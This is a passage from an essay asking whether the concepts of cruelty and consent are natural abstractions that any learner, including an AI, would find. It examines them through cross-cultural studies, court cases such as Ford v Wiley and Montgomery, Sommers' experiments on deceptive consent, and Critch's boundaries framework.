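We can express a version of his idea with a single number. Suppose an agent gives its own gains full weight and yours weight w. It will give up 3 units of benefit to give you 10 if 10w is more than 3, so w must be above 0.3. If w is zero, the agent is indifferent to you, and if w is negative, it wants you to suffer. Any learner that had to predict agents who affect one another might find w useful, whether or not those agents were human. How high w must be before we call someone kind, and towards whom, would still be among the details that Soares considers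 accidental. We also can't identify every case of cruelty from w, since the father who weeps while he beats his son gives the boy's good a lot of weight.

### A sphere and a human shape

Wentworth replied to Soares that human niceness may be natural only where most minds are human. This makes naturalness relative to an environment, as it already was for snow. A learner that had to deal with humans would have a use for the concept of human niceness, but one that lived among the mathematical aliens might not.

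Another commenter on the post distinguished two meanings of the claim that human values are a natural abstraction. The first is that human values are like a sphere, a shape that most civilizations would form a concept of without ever hearing about us. The second is that they are like the shape of a human body. Few aliens would think of that exact shape on their own, but any alien that dealt with humans would soon need a concept of it. The commenter thought the first claim false and the second probably mostly true, but added that there may be several valid ways to say what one person values, and several more ways to combine the values of many people.

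The two readings matter for different plans. A plan to raise an AI in conditions that would make it altruistic needs something like the sphere, because the AI has to develop the right values itself. The human shape is enough for a plan to find the concept of human values inside a trained AI and direct the AI's planning towards it.

For thick concepts, the sphere corresponds to the first position and the human shape to the fourth. McDowell would object that the comparison makes the fourth position look easier than it is. Anyone can measure a human body by eye or with a laser scanner, and he denied that an outsider could identify cruelty in a comparable way. But the outsider can now use verdicts, apologies, laws and quarrels as well as the acts themselves, and he may be able to predict which cruel acts will lead to an apology even if he can't see what unites them.

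### Two communities with one word

How far this helps depends on whose verdicts the outsider hears. Suppose a valley community and a nearby coastal community both use the word "cruel", and each discusses the same 100 acts and settles on a verdict about each act.

| | Coast says cruel | Coast says not cruel |
|---|---|---|
| **Valley says cruel** | 36 | 14 |
| **Valley says not cruel** | 14 | 36 |

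The 14 acts that only the valley condemns might be harsh punishments, which the coast thinks people deserve. The 14 that only the coast condemns might be cases of leaving an elderly parent to live alone.

Let the latent variable V be the valley's verdict on an act. The valley calls half the acts cruel, so a learner that knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about V. Suppose that any witness reports the verdict of his own community correctly 95% of the time. If a report matches V with probability p, whichever way V goes, the remaining uncertainty is

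H(V | report) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a witness from the valley, p is 0.95 and about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. A witness from the coast matches the valley's verdict only about 70% of the time, which leaves 0.88 bits. With a generous tolerance of 0.3 bits, V satisfies redundancy if both observables are reports from the valley, but fails by a wide margin if one comes from the coast.

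Asking more people on the coast hardly helps a learner predict the valley's verdict, because they are reporting a different one. Even after consulting everyone on the coast, the learner would still have about 0.86 bits of uncertainty about what the valley thinks. If the coastal witnesses were instead reporting the valley's verdict carelessly, and made their mistakes independently, a majority of 25 of them would be right about 98% of the time. This gives a practical way to tell a blurred concept from two different ones, because more evidence reduces the first kind of disagreement but barely changes the second.

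"Pain was intended" may do much better. Suppose pain was intended in half of the acts, and witnesses from both communities report this correctly 99% of the time. Either report then leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether pain was intended, so redundancy holds across the two communities. Mediation also holds if the witnesses err independently, but not if the same liar fools them both.

### Which observables count?

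So the valley's concept of cruelty is close to a natural latent over evidence from the valley, but far from one over evidence from both places. Both claims are true because they concern different observables.

Some choices of observables make the test too easy to pass. If the observables are only the verdicts of people who use a word in the same way, any such word passes, including a word for "head or thumb", because the test shows only that these people agree about how to use the word. The test would be more informative if one observable were people's verdicts and the other were something else, such as whether the victim later avoids the person who hurt him. A category that passed would then carry information about more than people's use of the word.

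Even this doesn't separate the first position from the fourth, because calling an act cruel can have effects of its own. In the valley, a man who beats his servant may lose his friends because people call him cruel, but his servant fears him for a different reason. We could compare places where people call such beatings cruel with places where they don't. If servants are equally afraid in both, their fear belongs to a pattern that doesn't depend on the label. If masters lose friends only where people call the beatings cruel, their disgrace belongs to a pattern that the practice of condemnation creates. Cruelty could easily be part of both patterns, in which case the first position is right about some of what we can predict from the word and the fourth is right about the rest.

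A learner that hears from both communities can learn both of their concepts. Suppose each observable now contains reports from three valley witnesses and three coast witnesses, with different witnesses in each observable. The latent variable is the pair of verdicts, one from each community, and its uncertainty before any reports is about 1.86 bits. If the witnesses err independently, either observable alone reduces this to at most about 0.12 bits, and the two observables are independent given both verdicts. The pair is therefore close to a natural latent, and the translation theorem applies to it. Another learner that fully explained the same evidence could also work out both verdicts to a good approximation, even if it organized its knowledge quite differently.

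The theorem treats the two verdicts the same way and doesn't determine which of them "cruel" should mean. This hardly matters to an interpreter, who can use the valley's concept when a valley speaker says "cruel" and the coast's when a coastal speaker does. But suppose the two communities jointly tell a machine never to do anything cruel. It could avoid the 36 acts that both condemn, avoid the 64 that at least one condemns, or follow one community and ignore the other. The people giving the order might not accept any of these. They may be like Dworkin's father, who wanted his children to be fair even where his own idea of fairness was mistaken. If so, they want the machine to avoid what really is cruel, and each community thinks the other is wrong about 28 of the 100 acts.

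## Cruelty: is there one pattern, and do societies agree on it?

Two people who disagree about whether a flogging was cruel may disagree about how much it hurt, what the flogger wanted, or whether the victim deserved it. A learner with no values of its own could investigate the first two by observation, so it matters which of these three questions people disagree about.

Philosophers since antiquity have agreed on roughly what cruelty is, according to Schotte (2023), who edited an anthology of their writings on the subject. They take it to be making someone suffer in an excessive and extremely reprehensible way. He thinks this agreement is superficial and hides changes in how they approached cruelty and judged it morally. "Excessive" and "reprehensible" are evaluative words, so people could accept the definition and still agree about hardly any cases. A more informative candidate for the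 core of the concept has three parts:

1. The act makes a creature suffer seriously.
2. The agent wants the suffering or doesn't mind it.
3. Nothing justifies that much suffering.

The father who weeps while he beats his son may meet the first and third conditions, but he doesn't meet the second. The three conditions therefore describe typical cases of cruelty but don't define it.

### What a learner could observe

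Pain has many observable effects. An animal in pain may limp, produce stress hormones and avoid the place where it was hurt. Several of these signs together are informative, though any one can mislead. Danbury and colleagues (2000) found that lame chickens ate more feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and the lamer they were, the more they ate.

According to Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, the suffering also has to be severe. Someone who enjoys causing a small embarrassment is nasty or mean, but not cruel. Pryor discusses a harder case from Hilary Putnam, in which a seducer prevents an innocent woman from developing her talents. She doesn't clearly suffer, yet Putnam thinks the seducer has been cruel. Pryor answers that she would suffer badly if she understood what he was doing. If such hypothetical suffering is enough for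 cruelty, a learner has to predict how she would feel if she knew the truth. This is harder than measuring stress hormones, but it is still a question about her psychology.

We could test the agent's attitude by offering him a painless way to get what he wants. Someone who minds the suffering will accept even if he has to give up a little more. Someone who doesn't mind will accept only if he gives up nothing extra, and someone who wants the suffering will give something up to keep the painful method. Pryor doubts that we can identify people's reasons without evaluating what they did. In his example, a man reveals that a friend's spouse is unfaithful and sincerely says he did it for the friend's own good, but we may still conclude that he acted cruelly. The example shows that people can be wrong about their own motives, but not that we must evaluate their actions to correct them. We could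 instead find out whether the man would have preferred to tell his friend in private.

### Does cruelty require enjoyment?

Pryor thinks a cruel agent acts in order to delight in someone's suffering, and that indifference is callousness, a closely related concept. Many people use the word "cruel" more broadly. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it both as "pleased with hurting others" and as "void of pity". The Animals Voice, an animal advocacy publisher, warns campaigners that if cruelty requires enjoyment, an experimenter or a factory farmer can escape the charge by examining his feelings and finding no pleasure.

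Mayes (2009), in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, asks which definition of cruelty would be most useful to science. He starts from Victor Nell's, which counts deliberately inflicting pain as cruel whether the agent is delighted or indifferent. Mayes objects that indifference has unrelated causes. A torturer may have become used to screams that once excited him, while most of us are just not moved much by the suffering of distant strangers. He thinks we group pleasure and indifference together because we find both morally abhorrent. If he is right, only our disapproval unites wanting the suffering with not minding it.

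Mayes proposes instead that cruelty is a creature's disposition to be rewarded by the perception of injury. The creature doesn't have to think about its victim's feelings. In his example, Seth enjoys hurting people but enjoys it less when someone makes him think about their pain, whereas Cyrus enjoys it only if he knows they are suffering. Mayes's definition covers both men, while Nell's covers only Cyrus.

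A learner that studied brains and behaviour might well find the disposition Mayes describes, but that disposition differs from what most people mean by cruelty. It would include a cat that finds the sight of an injured mouse rewarding and leave out a jailer who lets prisoners freeze because he is too lazy to light the stove. Mayes accepts that no scientific definition will match ordinary usage.

The case for grouping pleasure with indifference is stronger than he allows. He is looking for a common cause in the brain, but a learner might group people by what they are likely to do. Neither the sadist nor the indifferent jailer treats his victims' suffering as a reason to stop. A prisoner trying to predict his jailers' behavior could find this similarity useful even if it had a different cause in each man.

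### Necessary and disproportionate suffering

Part of the third condition is descriptive once we know the agent's aim. If a vet sets a dog's leg without anaesthetic when using it would have worked as well and cost no more, the dog's pain is unnecessary, and a learner could work that out without valuing anything. But some suffering is necessary for a purpose that doesn't justify it. A traditional Spanish bullfight requires wounding the bull, so to call the wounding cruel we have to judge that the spectacle isn't worth the bull's pain. A learner could measure the pain and the crowd's pleasure without finding out how much pleasure would justify how much pain.

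Pryor argues that the agent's reason also helps determine whether the suffering is excessive. The pain of a dentist's drill may be acceptable for the sake of a healthy tooth, but the same pain is excessive if somebody inflicts it for fun. This makes sadistic cases comparatively easy for a learner. Few people think that enjoying someone's pain justifies causing it, so the learner can usually predict their verdict from the fact that enjoyment was the only aim. Cases where the agent also wanted discipline, profit or knowledge are harder.

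*„Grausamkeit“ als essentiell umstrittener Begriff*, a German article on cruelty as an essentially contested concept, defines cruelty solely as the disproportionate infliction or allowing of pain, and accepts that this leaves the concept partly open. The definition can cover the weeping father, but only by relying entirely on disproportion, the part of the core that is hardest to observe.

### Intentions in ten societies

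Societies may also disagree about how much the agent's state of mind matters. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested this with 322 people in ten societies (*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, 2016). Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and the Himba, herders in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

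Each participant heard four stories about acts such as striking a man, stealing a bag, poisoning a village well or eating a forbidden food. The act was deliberate in one story and accidental in another. The other two didn't mention intention but gave the person either a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the person should be punished, and how others would regard him.

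Across the ten societies, an intention or motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 5. If half the participants would rate an accidental act at or above a certain level of harshness, about 83% would do so if the act were deliberate. The multiplier was about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the forbidden food. It also varied between societies, and in the statistical model it is about 3 for a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 for a society one standard deviation above. Intention had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, and had its largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa.

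In a second set of stories, one man struck another for various reasons. Nearly every society largely excused him if he acted in self-defence or had to get past the other man to reach a bucket and put out a fire. The odds of a harsher rating were about 25 times higher in the other versions. Participants in Los Angeles also made large allowances for insanity and honest mistakes, while those on Yasawa made none. In one version, the man struck a weak person to toughen him up, which he believed was praiseworthy but the rest of his community did not. No society treated this belief as an excuse, which suggests that the weeping father's good intentions might not excuse him either.

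Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. In Barrett and colleagues' data, differences in how societies judged particular offences accounted for more than twice as much variance as differences in the overall effect of intention. People in parts of Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose. Americans likewise ignore intentions when judging speeding. Apparent indifference to intention may also reflect local dangers. Where water is scarce, people may think anyone who puts anything in the well should have known better.

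### Distance and authority

Approval by an authority might change what people regard as justified. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, with 237 adults from five small-scale societies, Storozhnitsa and urban California. Their seven stories included a man beating his wife without provocation, a rape, and a bribe that caused an innocent person to be punished. Participants rated each act, then rated it three more times, supposing first that a local authority had said it was "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened in a distant society.

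Participants first rated the acts bad or extremely bad about 95% of the time, and Fessler and colleagues analysed only those cases. Distance in time and distance in space each made ratings milder in all seven societies. An authority's approval made them significantly milder in four and had a similar but non-significant effect in the other three. These reductions in severity, measured as odds ratios, were large in Storozhnitsa, intermediate in California and small on Yasawa. Participants generally still thought the acts were bad.

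Some participants may have been reporting what people in the distant society would think. Fessler and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it explains the pattern. Everyone also answered the three further questions in the same order, right after giving a first rating, and some may have assumed they should answer each one differently.

Both studies measured how bad people thought an act was, not whether they would apply a word for "cruel" to it. These judgements can differ. We may think it terrible that a careless driver killed a child, yet not call him cruel. Similarly, people on Yasawa might condemn accidental and deliberate poisoning about equally but use their nearest word for "cruel" only for the deliberate poisoner. We may also be less troubled by a massacre in ancient Rome than by one last week, yet consider both equally cruel.

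Research since 2020, such as Willemsen and Reuter's, has examined the words themselves more directly, but has mostly focused on what English speakers convey by them. To compare which acts people in different societies call cruel, researchers would have to ask about the nearest local word, and translators would need to choose that word without assuming the answer. If they picked a word that people use only for deliberate harm, the study would be bound to find that intention mattered.

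### Cruel treatment and cruel punishment in law

In 1822, the British Parliament passed an act "to prevent the cruel and improper Treatment of Cattle". Magistrates could fine anyone who "wantonly and cruelly" beat or ill-treated animals such as horses, cows and sheep. The act didn't cover dogs, and courts held that it didn't cover bulls either, so bull-baiting remained legal until Parliament banned it in 1835.

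Parliament already knew that cattle feel pain. Some followers of Descartes had denied it in the seventeenth century, but few people who worked with animals doubted it. Opponents of reform also did not need to deny that baiting was cruel. William Windham, who helped to defeat earlier bills against bull-baiting, argued that it was unfair to ban a poor man's sport while the rich went on hunting.

Later cases depended on the third condition. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), a farmer had sawn off his bullocks' horns close to the head, which made the animals easier to keep together and more valuable. The operation was extremely painful. Courts in Scotland and Ireland had allowed it, but the English judges held that it was cruel because the benefit was out of proportion to the pain. The judges reached opposite conclusions even though they understood what the operation did to the animals.

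American courts have faced similar problems because the Eighth Amendment, adopted in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1946, Louisiana's electric chair failed to kill Willie Francis, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether a second attempt would be cruel. It allowed the attempt by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority stressed that the failure had been an accident and that nobody had intended unnecessary pain. The dissenters thought the executioner's intentions made no difference to what Francis would suffer. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Court held that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs could be cruel, so American law doesn't require that anyone enjoy the suffering for a punishment to be cruel.

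In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the Eighth Amendment takes its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". Judges have since looked for those standards partly in state laws. In 1989, the Supreme Court allowed the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, when only two states with the death penalty had banned it. By 2002 eighteen had, and the Court reversed its decision.

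This test makes cruelty in law partly a social kind, since what counts as cruel can change when legislatures change what they accept. By this test alone, flogging would not be cruel if every state brought it back. The Court has avoided that conclusion by also judging for itself whether a punishment is proportionate.

### Did the concept change, or only beliefs?

Suppose that 15% of people in one century think it cruel to boil a lobster alive, and 45% do in the next. Assume that nobody thinks it cruel unless they believe that lobsters feel pain. Then

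P(thinks it cruel) = P(believes lobsters feel pain) × P(thinks it cruel | believes lobsters feel pain)

The share of people who believed that lobsters feel pain might have risen from 25% to 75%, while 60% of believers thought the practice cruel in both centuries. In that case, only a factual belief changed. Alternatively, 75% might have believed it in both centuries, while the share of believers who thought the practice cruel rose from 20% to 60%. The headline figures would be the same, but people's response to the same facts would have changed.

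So the test is whether people who share the same factual beliefs still differ in their judgments about cruelty. In practice, the beliefs and the judgments are not fully independent, because people who enjoy eating lobster have a reason to believe that lobsters feel nothing.

Even if verdicts still differ, people may have kept the concept of cruelty and changed their standards for applying it. The word "silly" is a clearer example of a changed concept. It once meant something like "blessed", and medieval speakers who saw what we call silly now would think we had changed the subject. Windham and the reformers, however, could argue about bull-baiting and still understand each other. Dworkin also applied his distinction between concepts and conceptions to the Eighth Amendment. He thought the amendment referred to cruelty itself, not to the punishments the framers considered cruel, so later judges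 could disagree with the framers about which punishments were cruel and still enforce the same amendment.

The 1822 act and the decision on dehorning therefore seem to reflect changes in standards, or in views about what the law should enforce, more than new factual beliefs. The 2002 decision seems similar, since the biggest change since 1989 was in the number of states with a ban. A change in factual belief is easier to see in Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022, which included crabs, lobsters and octopuses after a government-commissioned review found strong evidence that they are sentient.

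### Where people agree

The evidence favours the natural abstraction hypothesis most in the case of suffering. According to The Animals Voice's *Causing Animal Pain, Taking Animal Life*, cruelty is possible only where suffering is possible. People can revise their beliefs about suffering as they learn more about animals, but they still disagree about particular cases. *Just a Dog*, a study of cruelty to animals, describes dispatchers at a humane law enforcement agency who readily saw suffering in doubtful reports where the agency's officers did not. A veterinary examination might settle some of those disagreements, so they seem more like careless mistakes about a question with one right answer than evidence that there are two.

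The evidence about the agent's attitude is mixed. People in every society that Barrett and colleagues studied took some account of reasons for acting, so a learner that dealt with humans anywhere would probably need the concepts of intention and excuse. But the societies differed in how far they excused accidents and mistakes, and philosophers who speak the same language disagree about whether indifference is enough to make an act cruel.

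People disagree most about what justifies causing suffering, though nearly everyone excuses self-defence and some emergencies. Tanner (2015) points out that we would call many routine farming practices cruel if people did the same things to their pets. She concludes that we must either accept such treatment of pets or admit that the farming is cruel. Anyone who rejects both has to find a morally relevant difference between a pig and a dog. A learner could know how much each animal suffers and what the farmer wants, and still not know whether we are wrong to judge the two cases differently.

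## Consent: a boundary in the world or a rule set by institutions?

Adult humans, unlike pigs, can say whether they agree to how they are treated, and their answer often settles what other people may do to them. A surgeon and a mugger may both cut someone with a knife, but the surgeon's patient agreed to it. If this difference comes from how living things are built and how they let others cross their boundaries, many kinds of learner should find it. If it comes from rules about whose agreement counts and when, a learner would have to study those rules.

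### Boundaries and invitations

The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the best naturalistic case in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022). He argues that living systems need and maintain boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. He thinks the location of these boundaries isn't just a matter of the system's own opinion.

He describes them with a statistical idea called a Markov blanket. Let V be the state of the inside of a system, E the state of its environment and B the state of the boundary. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

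P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) · P(E | B)

Someone who knows the state of the boundary then learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. This is the mediation condition again, with the boundary as the latent variable.

Real boundaries leak and change. Critch's later post *«Boundaries», Part 3a* therefore follows the system over time and measures the leaks. It divides the boundary into an active part A, which the inside mainly controls, and a passive part P, which the outside mainly controls. The inward leak from one moment to the next is

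Infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

This is the number of bits of information that the present state of the outside adds about the inside and its actions a moment later, for someone who already knows the present state of the inside and the boundary.

Suppose a woman is at home and a visitor on her doorstep has a parcel under his coat, which is equally likely to be red or blue. The house is the system, the latch belongs to A and the doorbell to P. While the door stays shut, the colour of the parcel doesn't help predict what will be on her hall table a moment later, so it contributes nothing to infiltration. If he walks in and puts the parcel on the table, infiltration is one bit, whether she asked him in or he kicked the door down.

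Critch separates the two cases by looking at how the system makes decisions. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. If Alex approaches in a way that leaves Bailey's decision-making intact, and Bailey then opens up, what enters has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

Suppose the woman at the door wants company on half of all evenings. A visitor who waits for her to open it gets in on exactly those evenings, so whether he gets in carries one bit of information about what she wanted. A burglar with a crowbar gets in whether or not she wants company, so his entry carries no information about her wishes. A learner could tell the two apart from a record of her wishes and their entries, even if it placed no value on privacy.

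Critch also gives a reason why different minds might converge on respecting boundaries. Two parties can bargain sensibly only if each knows what it will have if the talks fail, and neither can know this if the other may enter its home and destroy what is there. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he suggests that even civilizations that never meet might reason their way to norms like "get my consent before entering my home". He offers much of this as speculation, though he suspects that a theorem underlies it.

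### Which boundary, and what counts as opening it

Physical influences have to cross the space between things, so over short enough intervals almost any closed surface is close to a Markov blanket, even an imaginary box around some empty pavement. Critch excludes the box by requiring that the boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep the system going. This requirement is still far too broad for consent. If a paramecium meets it, the cells of a tumour presumably do too, but a surgeon removing the tumour asks only the patient for consent. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI might search the world for the blankets of "the moral patients that we want the AI system to respect", but somebody would first have to decide who those moral patients are.

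Boundaries also contain other boundaries. If a teenager invites a visitor in and her father tells him to leave, the visitor can't work out whether to follow her decision or the household's by measuring infiltration. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, objects to Markov blankets because organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. This objection seems less serious for Critch, who needs only approximate boundaries and lets them change.

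It is also unclear what counts as an invitation. Imagine that a man threatens to hurt the woman's son unless she opens the door, or that he claims to be reading the meter. Either way, she decides to let him in, based on information that reached her in the normal way. We can't just ask whether she would have opened the door if she had known the facts and felt no pressure, because she might also have turned away an ordinary visitor if she had known how he votes. Everyone who says yes is ignorant of something and under some pressure, so we need to know how much of either makes consent invalid.

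Critch's own example of a hug at work depends on custom. An employee must ask before hugging his boss if their culture has a norm against touching people without their consent. Skin is a physical boundary in every culture, but it doesn't determine whether a colleague must ask.

### How much is enough?

Philosophers usually say, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* does, that valid consent requires competence, voluntariness and some understanding of what one is agreeing to. All three come in degrees.

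The philosopher Bromwich discusses a man who stood trial over alleged sexual activity with a person who had dementia. She points out that a person loses much of her control over who may touch her once others consider her incompetent. But the underlying abilities decline gradually. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision, and retaining it for a short time may be enough. A psychologist could establish that a patient remembers an explanation for four minutes, but not that four minutes is long enough. Age limits are more obviously conventional. The general age of consent to sex is 14 in Germany, 16 in England and 18 in California, so a seventeen-year-old with the same mental abilities can legally consent in London but not in Los Angeles.

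Understanding raises the same problem. Nadine Montgomery, a Scottish woman with diabetes, gave birth vaginally after her doctor chose not to mention a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. They did, and her son was badly injured. The Scottish courts held that the doctor had said enough, because other responsible doctors would also have kept quiet. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court disagreed, because a reasonable person in Montgomery's position would have wanted to know. The courts agreed about the risk and what she had been told, but disagreed about how much a doctor must disclose. Philosophers also disagree about whether ignorance matters. According to *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance*, some hold that false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy but ignorance doesn't, and others hold that neither does.

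Suppose a drowning man promises a boatman £10,000 to pull him out. If the boatman has a duty to rescue him, he is threatening to withhold something he owes; if not, he is making a greedy offer. The water, the boat and the price are the same in both cases, so we have to decide what people owe strangers before we can decide whether the man agreed voluntarily or under threat.

Milder pressure is just as hard to classify. When experimenters asked people to hand over their phones for a search, almost everyone did, but far fewer people in a separate group thought such a search reasonable, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of Roseanna Sommers, who helped run the study. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) reports that telling people about their rights first may make little difference, and suggests that people comply because refusing is awkward, not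 because they don't know they can refuse. Whether they consent depends on how much awkwardness we expect people to put up with.

### What ordinary people count as consent

Courts and philosophers generally hold that a serious lie cancels consent. On this view, a man who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is trespassing. American law makes a notable exception for sex. When Sommers published *Commonsense Consent* in 2020, only seven states treated fraud of any kind as cancelling consent to sex.

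She asked American adults about such lies in a series of online experiments. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her that he is single, and she sleeps with him. A hundred people rated how far Ellen had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average was 77, and about a third gave the maximum. They weren't defending Frank, whose behaviour they rated 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Other groups read about other lies:

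| What the person who agreed did not know | Mean consent rating |
|---|---|
| The police were looking for guns, not drugs | 82 |
| The sexual partner was married | 77 |
| The house had termites | 73 |
| The research had a different purpose | 73 |
| Insurance would not cover the ankle operation | 67 |
| The sexual partner had HIV, and passed it on | 49 |

People think some things, such as a threat, can invalidate a yes. To test whether participants meant only that the person had said yes, Sommers wrote a story in which Kevin threatens to spread Ann's embarrassing secret unless she sleeps with him, and she does. The average consent rating was 31, compared with 76 when Kevin lied about being married, although a separate group had judged the threat and the lie about equally wrong.

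Participants also thought that a yes obtained by lying made some moral difference. In another story, a surgeon who is already operating on a patient's ankle also fixes her bunion, knowing she doesn't want this done unless her insurance pays. Participants were less inclined to punish him for operating against her wishes if he had lied to get her agreement than if she had refused (5.0 against 6.2 on a seven-point scale). But they rated the deceived patient's consent at only 42 out of 100 on average, so people don't accept every yes obtained by a lie.

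Sommers then asked which lies matter. When a man impersonated his twin brother in order to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, participants rated her consent at 26 on average. This could be because people care a great deal about whom they sleep with, or because the partner's identity is part of what the act is. To separate these explanations, Sommers described Brett, who volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to be useful. In one version the professor lies about which part of Brett's body he will examine, and in the other about whether the students will learn anything. Participants recognized that Brett cared more about the students' learning, yet they thought the lie about the body part undermined his consent more. Two similar stories, about a tattoo and a purchase, gave the same result.

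The ordinary standard of consent is far from the philosophers' view, on which consent protects each person's power to decide what matters to her. It seems to depend on what kind of act people think took place, and a learner might be able to work it out from how people talk about actions. Sommers (2023) reports in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* that a linguistic test involving the word "by" predicts people's consent judgements, but a test of what someone was "basically doing" does not. It would be useful to know whether speakers of other languages divide up actions the same way.

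Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, used stories about sex, medicine and police entry. People were less likely to accept consent as valid if the person giving it lacked the ability to make autonomous decisions. If she had the ability but didn't use it, they accepted her consent, even when she chose irrationally. This part of the ordinary concept may be comparatively easy to learn, because a learner can see evidence of an ability in many decisions and doesn't have to reconstruct how someone reasoned on one occasion. The learner would still need to know how much ability is enough.

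### Is consent a thick concept?

These results suggest that "consent" is partly evaluative. If the word were purely descriptive, Ann's yes to Kevin would have settled whether she consented. Instead, participants considered whether her yes gave him permission, which is partly an evaluative question.

But "consent" isn't evaluative in the way "cruel" is. People who condemned Frank still said that Ellen had consented. In one pair of stories, the police lied to get into a man's home and found either child pornography or a bootleg recording of a musical. Participants thought the man a much worse person in the first story (86 against 44 out of 100), but their ratings of his consent hardly differed (72 against 78). Saying that someone consented means that another person didn't wrong her in one particular way, and both of them may still have behaved badly. American law relies on this narrow judgement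 nearly everywhere. Pozen and Levinson (2026) note that consent separates contracts from promises that aren't binding, and neighbourly visits from trespass.

Consent is a thick concept if we count a judgement about permission as an evaluation. Because the concept is narrow, a learner can predict whether people will call an act consensual without knowing whether they approve of it. The learner does need to know what cancels a yes, and sometimes even a valid yes isn't enough. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, which supports the boundaries approach, says that consent removes the conflict when a surgeon operates, but concedes that it doesn't always do so when someone crosses a boundary.

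### Whose agreement does a doctor need?

In 1914 New York's highest court declared that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to his own body. Chinese regulations of 1994 required hospitals to get both the patient's consent to surgery and a signature from a relative or someone else connected with the patient. In 2007 Li Liyun, who was heavily pregnant and critically ill, reached a Beijing hospital with her partner. He refused to sign for a caesarean, the hospital wouldn't operate without his signature, and she and the baby died. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires the patient's explicit consent, or that of close relatives when explaining matters to the patient is impossible or "inappropriate". The word "inappropriate" leaves room for the older practice of telling a family about a cancer before telling the patient.

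Some medical research requires a community's agreement as well. In 2010 geneticists published DNA sequences from four San men in Namibia. The men had agreed, but San leaders complained that nobody had consulted the community, and in 2017 San groups in South Africa issued a code in which they ask researchers to seek the community's approval. Critch's framework helps explain the complaint, because one man's DNA also carries information about his relatives, but the framework doesn't establish whether the relatives should be able to refuse.

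Individual and family consent may differ less than the rules suggest. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, point out that patients who decide for themselves still depend heavily on what other people know. A family that helps a patient think may make her decision more her own, but a rule that gives her partner a veto can block an operation she wants.

### From resistance to agreement in rape law

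American courts once counted sex as rape only if the woman had resisted to the utmost. In 1879 a Wisconsin court held that if she submitted while she still had the power to resist, however reluctantly, the man hadn't raped her. Under many later statutes, the test was instead whether he had used or threatened force.

Several European countries have recently moved to definitions of rape based on consent. Poland's took effect in February 2025 and Norway's in July, and France added non-consent to its definition in November. French law now says that consent must be free, informed, specific, prior and revocable, and that courts can't infer it from silence alone. The lower house of Italy's parliament also passed a bill based on free consent in November, but in January 2026 the head of the Senate's justice committee proposed asking instead whether the act was against the person's will. The choice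 between these tests matters most when someone freezes and says nothing. She hasn't agreed, but a prosecutor may find it harder to show that the act was against her will.

Consider how three of these laws would treat Kevin, who threatened to spread Ann's secret:

- New York's definition of forcible compulsion, as Sommers quotes it, requires physical force or a threat of death, injury or kidnapping. Kevin's threat is none of these, so he isn't guilty of rape by force.
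- Delaware's code, in the 2018 version she cites, has a separate offence of sexual extortion, which covers threats to expose a secret in order to subject someone to contempt or ridicule. Kevin could be guilty of that.
- The French definition says that there is no consent where someone uses a threat of any kind. A court could convict him of rape.

Ann said and felt the same things in each case. To that extent, legal consent is a social kind, and a legislature can change its limits by passing a statute.

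### Communicated permission

One could reply that these rules disagree only about the details of the same act, in which someone communicates permission for others to do what they would otherwise not be allowed to do. The French and Chinese rules both require this permission, but differ about who must give it and what invalidates it.

This core seems to be a real pattern. Suppose that nine visitors in ten have an invitation, and that 1% of invited visits and 95% of uninvited ones lead to a complaint. Our uncertainty about whether a visitor was invited starts at about 0.47 bits and falls to an average of about 0.09 once we know whether anyone complained. We can also infer the invitation from what people say beforehand, so "invited" comes fairly close to a natural latent over what is said before the visit and whether anyone complains after it, provided nothing else connects them. A learner that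 watched people's front doors for a week would probably form the concept.

But the core doesn't cover every rule that people have defended in the name of consent. Until 1991, English law treated a wife as having consented to sex with her husband by marrying him, so her status as his wife overrode any refusal she communicated.

A communicated yes isn't sufficient for consent either. In 1992 a man broke into a Texas woman's bedroom and threatened her with a knife. She agreed to intercourse if he wore a condom, because she feared HIV infection. A grand jury refused to indict him for rape, apparently because several members thought her request amounted to consent. The decision caused an outcry, and another grand jury later indicted him.

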